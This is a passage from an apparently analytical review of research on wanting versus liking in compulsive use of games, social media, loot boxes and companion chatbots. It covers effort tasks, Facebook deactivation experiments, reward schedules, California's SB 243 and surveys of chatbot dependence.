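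More intense use was modestly associated with more wanting before and during use (standardised slopes of 0.23 and 0.18), and much more strongly afterwards (0.48). Liking was slightly lower in more intense users before and during use, but intensity and the other factors explained only 1–3% of the variation in liking. The pattern was broadly similar for substances and behaviours. File and colleagues pooled the ten behaviours, so the results for social media or gaming alone might differ.

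The strongest result is the least surprising, because someone who plays games for five hours every day has to break a routine to abstain for 24 hours, while someone who plays on Saturdays can do it without noticing. The before and during questions are fairer because they set no time limit. But people need willpower only when they have some reason to hold back, so even these ratings probably measure conflict with their plans as well as wanting. Willpower is therefore a good measure of compulsive use but a less pure measure of wanting.

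### Gaming disorder

Gaming is the closest of these activities to a recognised addiction, and researchers can study people with a diagnosable disorder rather than people who feel they play too much. Ma, Wang and colleagues (*Wanting-liking dissociation and altered dopaminergic functioning*, 2024) gave two reaction-time tests to 74 people, some with gaming disorder and the rest regular players without it.

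In the wanting test, participants sorted pictures with two keys. In one round, game images shared a key with pictures that belonged under "I want". In another, they shared a key with pictures that belonged under "I don't want". People should respond faster when the pairing matches their own associations, so the researchers calculated

D = (average time with the mismatched pairing − average time with the matched pairing) / standard deviation of the times

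If someone took 800 milliseconds to respond when games were under "I don't want" and 700 when they were under "I want", with a standard deviation of 200, D would be 0.5. The liking test worked the same way, with pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

People with gaming disorder scored higher than regular players on the wanting test but not on the liking test, and the gap between a person's two scores was larger in more severe cases (r = 0.40). Using regular players as the comparison group is a strength because both groups had plenty of experience with games.

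The liking test gives odd results, though. Participants sorted cartoon images alongside the game images, so the scores show how they reacted to games compared with cartoons. The average liking score was clearly negative, which would normally mean that participants associated pleasantness more with cartoons than with games. But regular players probably don't enjoy cartoon pictures more than the games they keep playing. The test may have measured reactions to the images rather than the pleasure of playing.

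Ma and colleagues also scanned the brains of 65 people with gaming disorder, 31 with tobacco use disorder and 71 with neither. When the first two groups saw pictures of gaming or smoking, regions that the researchers had assigned to wanting were more strongly connected than in the comparison group. They found no significant difference in the regions assigned to liking. In a third study, neuromelanin, a pigment that builds up in dopamine cells, gave stronger signals in 16 people with gaming disorder and 14 with tobacco use disorder than in 30 people with neither.

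These scans suggest that gaming disorder resembles tobacco addiction in some respects. Like the earlier scans of gamblers, though, they can't show whether the problem or the brain difference came first. Connections between brain regions are also an indirect measure of pleasure, and the third study was very small.

### Clicking for minutes of TikTok

Laboratory researchers measure how much an animal wants a reward by how hard it will work for it. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues applied this idea to TikTok in two preregistered experiments, reported in the 2026 preprint *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*

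Participants first clicked a mouse as fast as they could, so the researchers could adjust the task to each person's speed. They then received a series of offers, each worth between two and five points. An easy offer required clicking at 30% of top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest required 90% for 17 seconds. Anyone who refused an offer waited for the same number of seconds and received one point. The researchers told participants that more points would give them more time on TikTok and less time reading magazines in a waiting period afterwards, but everyone got the same amount of time.

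Gunschera and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's choices. In the version that predicted them best, the value of an offer is

SV = β_R·R − β_E·E²

and the chance of accepting it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + SV))

- R is the number of points on offer and E is the level of effort.
- β_R is how much the person cares about extra points.
- β_E is how much the person dislikes extra effort.
- α is the *acceptance bias*, a general readiness to say yes whatever the offer.

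When the points in an offer balance the effort, SV is 0. A person with an α of 0 then accepts the offer half the time, compared with 73% of the time for an α of 1 and 88% for an α of 2. Gunschera and colleagues used α as their measure of wanting.

The researchers measured liking by asking people, as they used the platform, how pleasant it was at that moment. This is close to experienced utility and better than asking whether social media generally makes them happy.

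**TikTok and Netflix.** In Experiment 1, 95 people aged 18 to 27 did the task once for TikTok and once for Netflix, about a week apart. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok. The evidence for this was strong, with the data about 145 times as likely if the gaps differed as if they didn't. The gap was larger because people liked TikTok less, while wanting was about the same for both platforms.

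This result is the opposite of what incentive-sensitisation theory predicts, which is that wanting grows. But it does not clearly refute the theory, because the theory concerns changes in one person over time, and Experiment 1 compared two products. Ten minutes of a chosen film may be more pleasant than ten minutes of short videos. Similarly, if researchers found a larger gap between wanting and liking for a companion app than for word games, they would have to check whether people wanted the app more or liked it less.

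Experiment 2 compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. Both groups did the task online, once for normal TikTok and once for a *devalued* version in greyscale without sound.

The self-described addicts liked TikTok more than the others did, by 0.41 standard deviations, but did not want it measurably more. They were also no less sensitive to devaluation. The data were about nine times as likely if the groups were equally sensitive as if the addicts were less sensitive. Among all participants, neither wanting nor the gap between wanting and liking was related to scores on a standard social media addiction questionnaire.

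Gunschera and colleagues conclude that problematic TikTok use probably doesn't work like a drug addiction. They add that people who feel unable to control their use still deserve help, and that questionnaires may measure distress or a sense of lost control.

### The bias that did not move

Making TikTok greyscale and silent lowered liking for it by almost one standard deviation. Acceptance bias did not change. The estimated difference was 0.005 standard deviations, and the data were between six and seven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

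People would work as readily for a dull version of TikTok as for the real one, which at face value is wanting without liking. But this was true of the whole sample, including people who said they weren't addicted, so it could hardly explain why some users have a problem.

A more likely explanation is that acceptance bias is a poor measure of how much people want a particular reward. In the model, it is the part of a person's willingness to accept an offer that stays the same whatever the points and effort involved. Motives unrelated to TikTok could raise it. Refusing an offer meant sitting idle, so bored participants might prefer to click. Paid participants may also feel they ought to accept. Removing the colour from TikTok would not weaken either motive.

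Researchers could check whether acceptance bias measures wanting by offering points towards something nobody wants, such as minutes in front of a blank screen. If the bias stayed the same, it would be measuring willingness to go along with the task. The rest of the task seems to work, since people accepted more offers when the points were higher and the effort was lower. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a stronger pull multiplies the value of a reward, so it should also make people care more about extra points, but the three main tests used only acceptance bias.

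If a large loss of enjoyment doesn't change the measure, finding no difference between addicts and other users on it is weak evidence that they want TikTok equally. The comparison was also too imprecise to rule out a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if the groups wanted TikTok equally as if they didn't.

The liking result doesn't have this weakness because it depends on direct ratings. It suggests that many people who feel addicted to TikTok enjoy it a great deal, so their use may be compulsive without any decoupling of wanting from liking. Their liking could still have fallen from an even higher level, but a single session can't show whether it did.

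### Why the methods disagree

Questionnaires probably exaggerate the role of wanting, since some of them ask about urges twice. The effort task may miss it.

Timing is one reason, because the extra pull in Zhang and colleagues' formula applies only to rewards that are available immediately. In Experiment 1, people clicked for nearly half an hour before they could open TikTok, and the offers were for abstract points. Gunschera and colleagues also list reactions to cues among the features of addiction they did not test. A fairer test for a companion app would send users a message from their own character, require some effort to open it, and repeat this with a message from another app.

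The studies also examined different people. Ma and colleagues recruited players with gaming disorder, while Gunschera and colleagues relied on a single statement about feeling addicted. If the proportions were like those in Wadsley and Ihssen's survey, at most about one in five of the self-described addicts would meet a formal standard. If that fifth wanted TikTok a full standard deviation more than people who didn't feel addicted, and the other self-described addicts wanted it no more than those people did, the average difference between the groups would be about 0.2 standard deviations, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

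None of these researchers followed people from their first weeks of use, so they can't tell sensitisation from a desire that was strong from the start. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure wanting and liking repeatedly in new users who choose when to use the product.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Economists compare how much money people would accept to give up a product with how they feel after giving it up. They do not try to measure wanting in the brain or the laboratory.

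In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had randomly chosen users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to the American Economic Association's summary, people had to be paid an average of $180 to quit for a month. Those who quit reported higher well-being, although they should have been considerably worse off if choices are a guide to welfare. They spent less time online, watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. Many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

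The price measures decision utility, and the reports of well-being are closer to experienced utility. People who left Facebook also knew less about the news, and someone might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed or hear about a cousin's wedding, so the conflict between the two measures doesn't show that the $180 was a mistake. A simple misjudgement also doesn't seem to explain most of the price, which fell by only $14–18, or at most a tenth of the original average, after a month away. Participants also told the researchers that they had missed Facebook. These results are compatible with wanting that persists after people learn they feel slightly better without Facebook, but they are equally compatible with a stable judgement that Facebook is useful.

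The gains in mood are also small. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, describe two larger experiments before the 2020 election. Some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and a control group did so for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

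The average could be this small even if a few users had a serious problem. If 5% of users improved by 1.2 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average improvement would also be 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers who ran the experiment on a companion app would want to identify the likely 5% in advance, for instance by looking for people whose enjoyment had been falling or who had already tried to quit.

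### Limits that people set for themselves

People can use an app more than they intended without it lowering their mood. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to estimate how much smartphone use is unintended.

"Digital Addiction" (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly offered some people temporary payments to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that using social media today makes people use it more later. The experiment also let some people limit their own future screen time, and this reduced their use substantially. People with perfect self-control wouldn't need such limits.

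Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then used these results in an economic model to calculate how much people would use social media without self-control problems. They estimate that such problems cause 31% of use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on social media.

Here the standard for welfare is the person's own earlier plan, so the 31% is evidence about compulsive use, not about whether wanting has separated from liking. The figure is also a model-dependent average, not the share of people who are addicted.

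This design would work almost unchanged for companion chatbots. Researchers could pay some users to chat less for three weeks, offer others a limit they could set each morning, and ask everyone to rate their conversations. If Anna regularly set a limit of 20 minutes, overrode it at midnight and rated the extra time at 50, researchers would have evidence of her plan, her behaviour and her enjoyment. They couldn't reuse the social media estimate itself, because nobody knows whether conversations tempt people as often as feeds do.

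### Products that users wish did not exist

People may also keep using something they dislike because everyone around them uses it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this among US college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, first released as a working paper in 2023.

"When Product Markets Become Collective Traps: The Case of Social Media" asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram while other students kept using it. It also asked how much they would need, or would pay, if the others gave it up at the same time. In the working paper, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok while others stayed on it, but would pay an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up.

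The two answers are consistent. Suppose Ben rates his life at

- 50 if he and his friends all use the app
- 20 if his friends use it and he doesn't
- 60 if nobody uses it.

A user would lose 30 points of well-being if only he left the app, so he stays. He would gain 10 points if the app were removed for everyone. An economist who looked only at his refusal to leave would conclude that the app adds 30 points to his life, even though he would be better off if it had never existed.

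In this *collective trap*, people can use a product that makes them worse off without any gap between wanting and liking. Ben is choosing the best option open to him. He feels no irresistible urge and isn't mistaken about what he enjoys. So high use of a product that people say they regret isn't enough to show incentive sensitisation, even when the regret is sincere.

### A private chat without a network

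Most of this trap is absent from private chats. If Anna deletes her companion app, she doesn't miss a party invitation or leave anyone wondering why she has gone quiet. Her life without the app is about the same whether or not strangers keep using it. A weaker version of the trap could develop if her friends spent their evenings talking to chatbots and had less time for her, which would make her own app harder to replace. The experiments on TikTok and Instagram don't measure how likely that is.

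Because chatbots have no network of other users, they also lack some of the rewards that make social media hard to leave. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, surveyed 411 young adults about why they used social networks. The motives that best explained problematic use were social: managing the impression they made on others, comparing themselves with others and fearing that they were missing out. Enjoyment explained less. A chatbot has no audience of classmates or public count of likes. It can still give approval, and more reliably than classmates do, but it is an open question whether this has the same pull as approval from people who know the user.

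Private chats should therefore make the remaining results easier to interpret. When someone demands $180 to leave Facebook, part of that sum compensates for losing contact with other people. If Anna demanded the same amount to leave her companion app, researchers could rule out most reasons involving other people and ask whether she wanted to keep comfort that she enjoyed, a character she was attached to, or a chat that she expected to be dull.

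## Unpredictable rewards in games, feeds and chatbots

There are no friends in a private chat to keep Anna there, but like feeds and games, it may be unpredictable, since she can't tell in advance which reply will delight her. Critics often compare social media to slot machines for this reason, and an early draft of a California law would have stopped companion chatbots from rewarding people unpredictably. Unpredictable rewards make animals more drawn to the cues that signal them. There is less evidence for this in people, and a slot machine is a poor comparison for a chatbot that answers every message instantly and kindly.

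### Fixed and random schedules

A *reward schedule* is the rule that connects actions to rewards. One machine might pay out on every fifth press, while another has a one-in-five chance of paying out on each press. Over 100 presses, the first pays out 20 times and the second about 20 times.

The fixed machine has a natural stopping point after each payout, because the next four presses never pay. The random machine has no such point, because every press has a one-in-five chance of paying, however long ago the last payout came. *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* describes gambling as working on this kind of schedule, called a *random ratio*. On a similar schedule, called a *variable ratio*, the number of presses between payouts varies around an average.

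According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, variable-ratio schedules, which give a reward after an unpredictable number of actions, produce faster and steadier responses than rewarding every action. The responses also continue for much longer after the rewards stop. Part of the reason may be that it takes longer to notice the change. *Affective–associative two-process theory* traces this explanation through several older models. If a machine pays on every fifth press, a player knows something is wrong as soon as a fifth press fails to pay. If each press has a one-in-five chance of paying, five failures in a row happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and it takes 14 in a row before the chance of such a run falls below one in twenty (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04).

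Someone who keeps pressing may be waiting for enough evidence that the rewards have stopped, without any unusual urge, so persistence is weak evidence of wanting without liking. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites a finding that frequent gamblers take longer to stop responding once rewards end, but the researchers who reported it called the evidence on partial reward in gambling sparse.

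### Uncertainty and the pull of cues

Experiments with rats measure the pull more directly. A lever slides into the cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish. The rat doesn't have to press the lever, but some rats approach, sniff and bite it anyway. Researchers call this *sign-tracking* and take it as evidence that the cue itself has become attractive. Robinson and Berridge report that rats do this more when food follows the lever half the time than when it follows every time.

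This is a puzzle for the theory. If food that is certain to arrive has a value of 1, food with a 50% chance of arriving has a value of 0.5, so κ, the multiplier in Zhang and colleagues' formula, would have to more than double before the uncertain cue became more attractive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) points out that the original theory gives no reason for uncertainty to have this effect.

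They discuss two explanations. One uses *reward prediction errors*, the differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which dopamine cells seem to signal. When food always comes, the errors shrink to zero as the animal learns. When food comes with probability p, the animal gets 1 − p more than it expected on rewarded trials and p less on the others, however long it trains. The average size of the error is

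p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest, at 0.5, when the reward is a coin toss. The dopamine system may therefore never settle down. The other explanation is that an unreliable cue presents the animal with a difficulty, so stress systems mobilise effort and indirectly raise dopamine. This would fit the fact that animals offered a choice almost never prefer the uncertain reward. Uncertainty can make a rat chase a cue harder without making it the option the rat would pick.

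Robinson, Anselme and colleagues (2014), in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience*, found that uncertainty about rewards early in training persistently increased the pull of cues. Robinson and Berridge note that exposure to uncertain food rewards also makes rats react more strongly to amphetamine later and take more of it. This matters for chatbots because it suggests that something like sensitisation can begin without a drug.

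The human experiments mostly measure where people look. In a typical task, people search for a diamond among circles, and the colour of one circle shows how many points a correct answer could earn. A colour that is equally likely to mean 500 points or 10 draws people's gaze more than a colour that means a predictable reward. This happens even when the experimenters explain that the colour predicts nothing, although in one experiment the effect faded after the first block of trials.

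Heck and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked longest at cues that predicted rewards with moderate reliability, but more reliable cues did more to prompt them to act. If this holds outside the laboratory, a message at an odd hour may catch Anna's attention, but she may open the app because her character dependably comforts her.

### Loot boxes

Loot boxes are bundles of random items that players buy or earn in video games. They give out rewards much as slot machines do, and game companies often make the most desirable items the rarest. *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms* puts the chance of a valuable item below 1% in some cases. Even at 1%, about 37% of players who opened 100 boxes would not get the item (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and their chance on the next box would still be 1%.

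People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of r = 0.26, so either measure predicts about 7% of the variation in the other. Income doesn't seem to explain the correlation. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* reports that, among people with similar incomes, those at the highest risk of gambling harm spend the most.

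It's less clear whether loot boxes cause the problems or attract people who already have them. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* describes a study in which loot box spending predicted who would later start gambling and how much they would spend. That order is some evidence for a causal effect, but a person who enjoys risk might also encounter loot boxes first because they came with a game.

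Comparing loot boxes with direct purchases would help isolate the role of chance. Many games with loot boxes also sell specific items at a set price, so players can buy similar things without gambling. If people with gambling problems overspent equally on both, the random draw would be a less likely cause. Even if the draw clearly did cause overspending, that would not show that wanting had separated from liking, because players may enjoy the suspense. Researchers would have to ask how much players enjoy opening the boxes and whether that enjoyment fades as their spending grows.

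### Posting for likes

On social media the reward is often a "like". In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) treated posting to get likes as equivalent to an animal pressing a lever to get food. They analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about fashion and gardening.

Their model assumes that people balance two costs when they decide how long to wait between posts. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version, the total cost of a wait of τ days is

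C/τ + R̄τ

where C is how much the person minds the effort and R̄ is the average reward they have come to expect per day. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). Suppose C is 4. With an average reward of 1 a day, the best wait is two days, and with an average of 4 it is one day. More likes should therefore lead to faster posting.

For about 70% of the 2,039 Instagram users, this kind of model fitted the timing of posts better than one in which likes had no effect. The researchers also varied the rate of likes in an online experiment with 176 people, and the timing of posts changed as the model predicted.

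This is good evidence that people learn from likes, but it doesn't specifically support the slot-machine comparison, because the model uses the average reward. It predicts roughly the same posting rate for a user who gets 50 likes on every post as for one who gets either none or 100 with equal chance. The model also has no separate term for enjoyment. People post more when their posts get more likes, which is what we would expect if they wanted likes exactly as much as they enjoyed them.

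The heaviest posters may respond to rewards less than others do. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 people posted on Twitter, now X. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. More frequent posters showed more signs of habit, as did men and older people.

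Habit is a broad category here. Someone who posts every morning because their job requires it would post at a steady pace regardless of likes, and the model could classify this as habit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that very frequent use reflects a very strong pull.

Researchers would find it harder to fit such models to companion chatbots, because the pleasure a user gets from a reply isn't recorded the way likes are on a social media platform. Estimating that pleasure from how long the user stayed or how much they wrote would be circular, since those are the behaviours the models are meant to explain.

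### Chatbot features that resemble games

Some chatbot features resemble random rewards. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, cite an earlier analysis of chatbot interfaces that identified features with addictive potential: replies that vary, empathy and agreeableness, notifications, and text that appears immediately. Of these, only the variation in replies and the timing of notifications involve much uncertainty.

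A chatbot's replies vary because a language model normally generates each word partly by chance, so the same message can get a different answer each time. This resembles a slot machine only to the extent that some replies are much better than others and the user can't tell which are coming. New content alone doesn't make a reward uncertain, since a detective series can have a different murderer every week and still be equally enjoyable each time.

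The button that regenerates a reply, or the swipe that brings up another, is the closest thing to a lever. People can have good reason to use it. Suppose replies are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and Anna can always go back to the best one so far. If that one has value x, the average improvement from one more swipe is

(100 − x)²/200

This comes to 12.5 points when x is 50, 2 points when it is 80 and half a point when it is 90. If each swipe uses up one point's worth of time and effort, she should stop once she has a reply worth about 86. It would be sensible for her to swipe regularly with a reply worth 50. If she kept swiping with one worth 95, and was annoyed with herself for it, her urge might be more like a gambler's.

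Unprompted messages follow a different schedule. If a character writes at random times, about once every five hours, checking the app more often won't produce more messages. It only lets Anna find them sooner. Still, Heck and colleagues report that animals show more interest in a cue when the time between trials varies unpredictably. Turning off notifications removes the lit screen that triggers her urge, but if messages still arrive at random, it gives her a reason to keep checking. Having the app deliver them all at 6 p.m. would solve both problems.

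Companies can sell collectible characters and paid extras randomly or directly. A random draw for a character is a loot box, in a format that game players call *gacha*. A voice or an outfit with a set price is a direct purchase. A blurred picture that Anna must pay to see falls between the two, because she knows she will get a picture but not whether she will like it. The offer appeals to her curiosity, as do some manipulative replies to goodbyes.

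### The case for certainty

Shen and colleagues call a chatbot an "AI genie" because users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which is almost the opposite of an unpredictable reward. They draw on Reddit posts by people who felt addicted, and they stress customisation, agreeableness and instant feedback. These posts can't rule out a role for chance, because users may not notice how a reward schedule affects them. One user did blame the variety of new responses.

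Under the theory, a certain reward could plausibly increase wanting too, because κ magnifies only immediate rewards. A feed may require ten minutes of scrolling before anything good appears, while a comforting reply is always one message away. An evening cue could therefore trigger a strong urge to use a chatbot even when the reward is predictable. Ease could also increase use without changing wanting, since a mediocre reward is worth having when it takes almost no effort to get.

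The two accounts predict different reactions when a chatbot gets worse. Suppose 95% of its replies please Anna. If replies are independent, two given replies in a row would both disappoint her only 1 time in 400, so she should notice a decline within a few messages. If only 20% pleased her, a long run of dull replies would seem normal and she might persist through it. On this reasoning, people should abandon a reliable chatbot soon after a bad update. If they stay, habit or attachment is a better explanation than the unpredictable rewards that keep people playing slot machines.

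A chatbot could also become more like a slot machine as its user gets bored. Suppose 95% of replies delighted Anna at first and only 20% do now. By the formula for prediction errors, the average error has grown from about 0.1 to 0.32, though the chatbot hasn't changed. This is speculation, but it is one way falling enjoyment could strengthen the urge to use a chatbot.

The chatbot trials in the earlier sections varied warmth, voice, topic and replies to a goodbye. None of them varied unpredictability while holding the average quality of replies constant, which would test the analogy. Researchers could generate several replies to each message and have independent judges score them. One group would always get replies scoring about 60, while another would get replies scoring 40 or 80 at random. If people in the mixed group came back more often when nobody was paying them, but enjoyed the chats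 no more, unpredictability would have raised wanting relative to liking. The researchers should ask about enjoyment during the chats, because the high-scoring replies could make people remember a chat as more enjoyable than it was.

### California's discarded rule

Even without such an experiment, California legislators considered restricting unpredictable rewards from companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as Senate Bill 243, became law on 13 October 2025. Earlier drafts required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users at irregular times or after a varying number of actions, or from encouraging them to engage with it more, use it more or reply more often. The clause appears in committee analyses for both the state Senate and Assembly.

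The revised bill replaced the ban on unpredictable rewards with a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. According to the final Senate analysis, the Assembly's amendments significantly narrowed the bill.

The discarded clause would have been hard to apply. If a "reward" meant points or collectible characters, the clause would have banned loot boxes but not affected ordinary conversation. If a pleasing reply also counted, nearly every chatbot would have violated it, because their replies vary in quality. On the AI genie account, a company could have complied by making its chatbot flatter users more consistently. The words about encouraging engagement would have covered that design, but they might also have covered a chatbot that people used more because it had become more helpful.

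Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human addresses deception more than compulsion. Karen Shen and her co-authors think such reminders could help, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), and some users do seem to be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. But one participant in their study wrote that the hardest part was knowing it wasn't real and being too used to it to stop. A cue-triggered urge doesn't depend on a false belief, so correcting the belief may not reduce the urge.

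Timing is another difficulty. An earlier version of the bill required a notice at the start of each conversation and at least every three hours after that. A notice or break reminder every three hours would reach someone who role-plays from dinner until midnight, but not someone who opens the app 20 times a day for five minutes. Yet on social media, wanting was more closely related to how often people checked than to how long they spent. Anna is rarely in the app for three hours and had already decided to be asleep, so a limit she set herself on late-night openings would suit her better.

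## Surveys, usage records and users' own accounts

Most of the chatbot trials recruited volunteers and told them to start chatting. Surveys, usage records and Reddit posts describe people who took up chatbots on their own, including some who say they can't stop. If there are many users like Anna, they should turn up in these sources. But researchers have rarely asked these people how much they enjoy the conversations, so there is far more evidence of strong wanting than of weak liking.

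### What the questionnaires ask

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used AI chatbots at least once a week. They took many of their questions from existing scales of dependence on AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI for a year, applying their own scale to measure how intensively people used it. The table sorts some of the items by what a high score would mainly indicate.

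| Mainly indicates | Item (paraphrased) | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Urge or need | always needing chatbots to be available | Milton and colleagues |
| Urge or need | feeling uneasy, anxious or upset when unable to use them | Milton and colleagues |
| Urge or need | feeling out of touch after a while without them | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |
| Enjoyment | finding chatbots exciting | Milton and colleagues |
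| Enjoyment | using them for the pleasure of getting to know the chatbot | Milton and colleagues |
| Harm | relying on them too much | Milton and colleagues |
| Amount of use | having them as part of a daily routine | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |
| Unclear | becoming fully absorbed | Milton and colleagues |
| Unclear | being sorry if they were no longer available | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |

The first enjoyment item comes from a scale of general attitudes to AI, and the second from a list of reasons for using chatbots. The dependence items instead cover need, distress and loss of control, so a person can score high whether or not they still enjoy using the chatbot.

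The last two items are ambiguous. A person may become absorbed in a conversation because they enjoy it or because they can't stop, and people are sorry to lose things they enjoy as well as things they crave. At the start of the Character.AI study, the item about being sorry averaged 4.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the item about feeling out of touch averaged 3.54. The typical user would apparently miss the chatbots but doesn't feel out of touch without them.

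Combining the items into one score hides such differences. The Character.AI scale averages seven items, including daily minutes of use, the number of chatbots a person can confide in, and pride in using chatbots. Ben, who enjoys his chats more every week, could get the same score as Anna.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 users of AI companions, 110 of whom also had four weekly chats with a new, generic chatbot. The paper defines 20 concepts, including attachment, tolerance and withdrawal, but not the user's enjoyment. By the third week, participants saw the generic chatbot much as they saw their own companions. This is a reason to doubt that every bond is with one irreplaceable character, though a person can have similar impressions of two chatbots and still miss only one.

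### Young adults who feel dependent

In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 of the 290 young adults agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots. Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, and their use had grown more over time. Typical session length did not differ reliably between the two groups. Surveys of social media similarly found that wanting was more closely related to how often people checked than to how long they stayed.

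Long sessions could still matter. Milton and colleagues counted a difference only if it exceeded 0.7 standard deviations and survived a strict correction for testing many items at once, so they would not have counted a moderate difference in session length.

The people who felt dependent mostly disagreed with the items that are supposed to measure dependence. Their median answer on relying too much was 2 on a four-point scale, and they typically gave the lowest answer when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access. Either the scales don't measure what these people mean by dependence, or these people use the word more loosely than a clinician would. The second explanation is quite likely, because far more young adults call themselves addicted to social media than reach the threshold on an addiction scale.

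Their kind of dependence also differs from Anna's. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. The others wrote about coursework, programming and everyday decisions. One student used a chatbot to get assignments over with, knowing that this wouldn't help later. A programmer had noticed their coding skills weakening. Becker and Murphy's model could explain this dependence without any cue-triggered urge, and pleasure plays little part in it.

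The dependent group found chatbots slightly more exciting than the others did (median 4.5 versus 4 out of 5). We would expect the reverse if dependence usually went with low enjoyment. But being excited about chatbots is different from enjoying conversations with them, and a one-time survey can't show whether anyone's enjoyment has fallen.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. On average a year later, 439 of them completed a second survey. About a quarter of these (108) had stopped using the service, either because they had managed to quit or because they had lost interest.

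People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use nearly doubled the odds, which would raise a 75% chance of continuing to about 85%. People who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else. Intensive early users tended to use the chatbots more for companionship later, whatever their original purpose.

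Persistence of this kind fits almost every explanation of heavy use, because people who like something, need it or do it out of habit all tend to still be doing it a year later.

The researchers also measured well-being with six statements about life in general, such as being satisfied with it or feeling lonely. These statements don't measure liking in the sense of pleasure during a chat. Anna could enjoy every conversation and be miserable for the rest of the day. In simplified form, the model for well-being at the second survey is

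W₂ = rW₁ + bU₂ + cU₁ + controls

- W₁ and W₂ are well-being at the first and second surveys.
- U₁ and U₂ are chatbot use at the same two times.
- r is how strongly earlier well-being predicts later well-being.
- b is the association between use and well-being at the second survey.
- c is the association between use at the first survey and well-being a year later, after allowing for everything else.

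For intensity of use, c was −0.03 and not distinguishable from zero. The association that ran through continued use was also about −0.03, but the researchers estimated it precisely enough to rule out zero. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would, through continued use, end the year about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in any one person's life, but as with the deactivation of Facebook, a few people can have serious problems even when the average effect is small.

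Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the link mainly to displacement, meaning that heavier users spent less time with other people in person. Their figures suggest that displacement accounts for only between a quarter and a third of the association between intensity and well-being. The part of the association that ran through time with people was −0.02, and the remainder was −0.06, although the remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

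### Unhappy users and missing users

In the equation, U₂ and W₂ come from the same survey, so it is hard to tell which came first. Suppose someone moves to a new city in the tenth month. She sees her friends less, becomes unhappy and starts chatting every night. The second survey would record heavy use, little time with people and low well-being, even if the chatbot had done no harm or had helped a little. Her answers from the first year, when she was happy, wouldn't correct for this.

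The researchers tried to address the problem by simulating how much people had used the chatbots between the two surveys, using a mixture of their first and second answers. The association with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. If months of heavy use gradually wore people down, earlier use should matter a good deal. The weakening fits better with unhappiness leading to use, or with an effect that depends on recent use. The simulation can't establish which explanation is right, because it contains no new information about use between the surveys.

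Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that fall came from a change in who answered. The second average leaves out nearly two thirds of the original participants, and people who started with higher well-being were less likely to return.

Heavy users were also less likely to return. The odds of returning fell by about 37% for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, so the people who most resemble Anna are under-represented. Most of the loss occurred because almost 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment platform. About nine in ten of those who remained took part. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a standard correction that estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts for it. As they acknowledge, this can't remove bias from anything they didn't measure.

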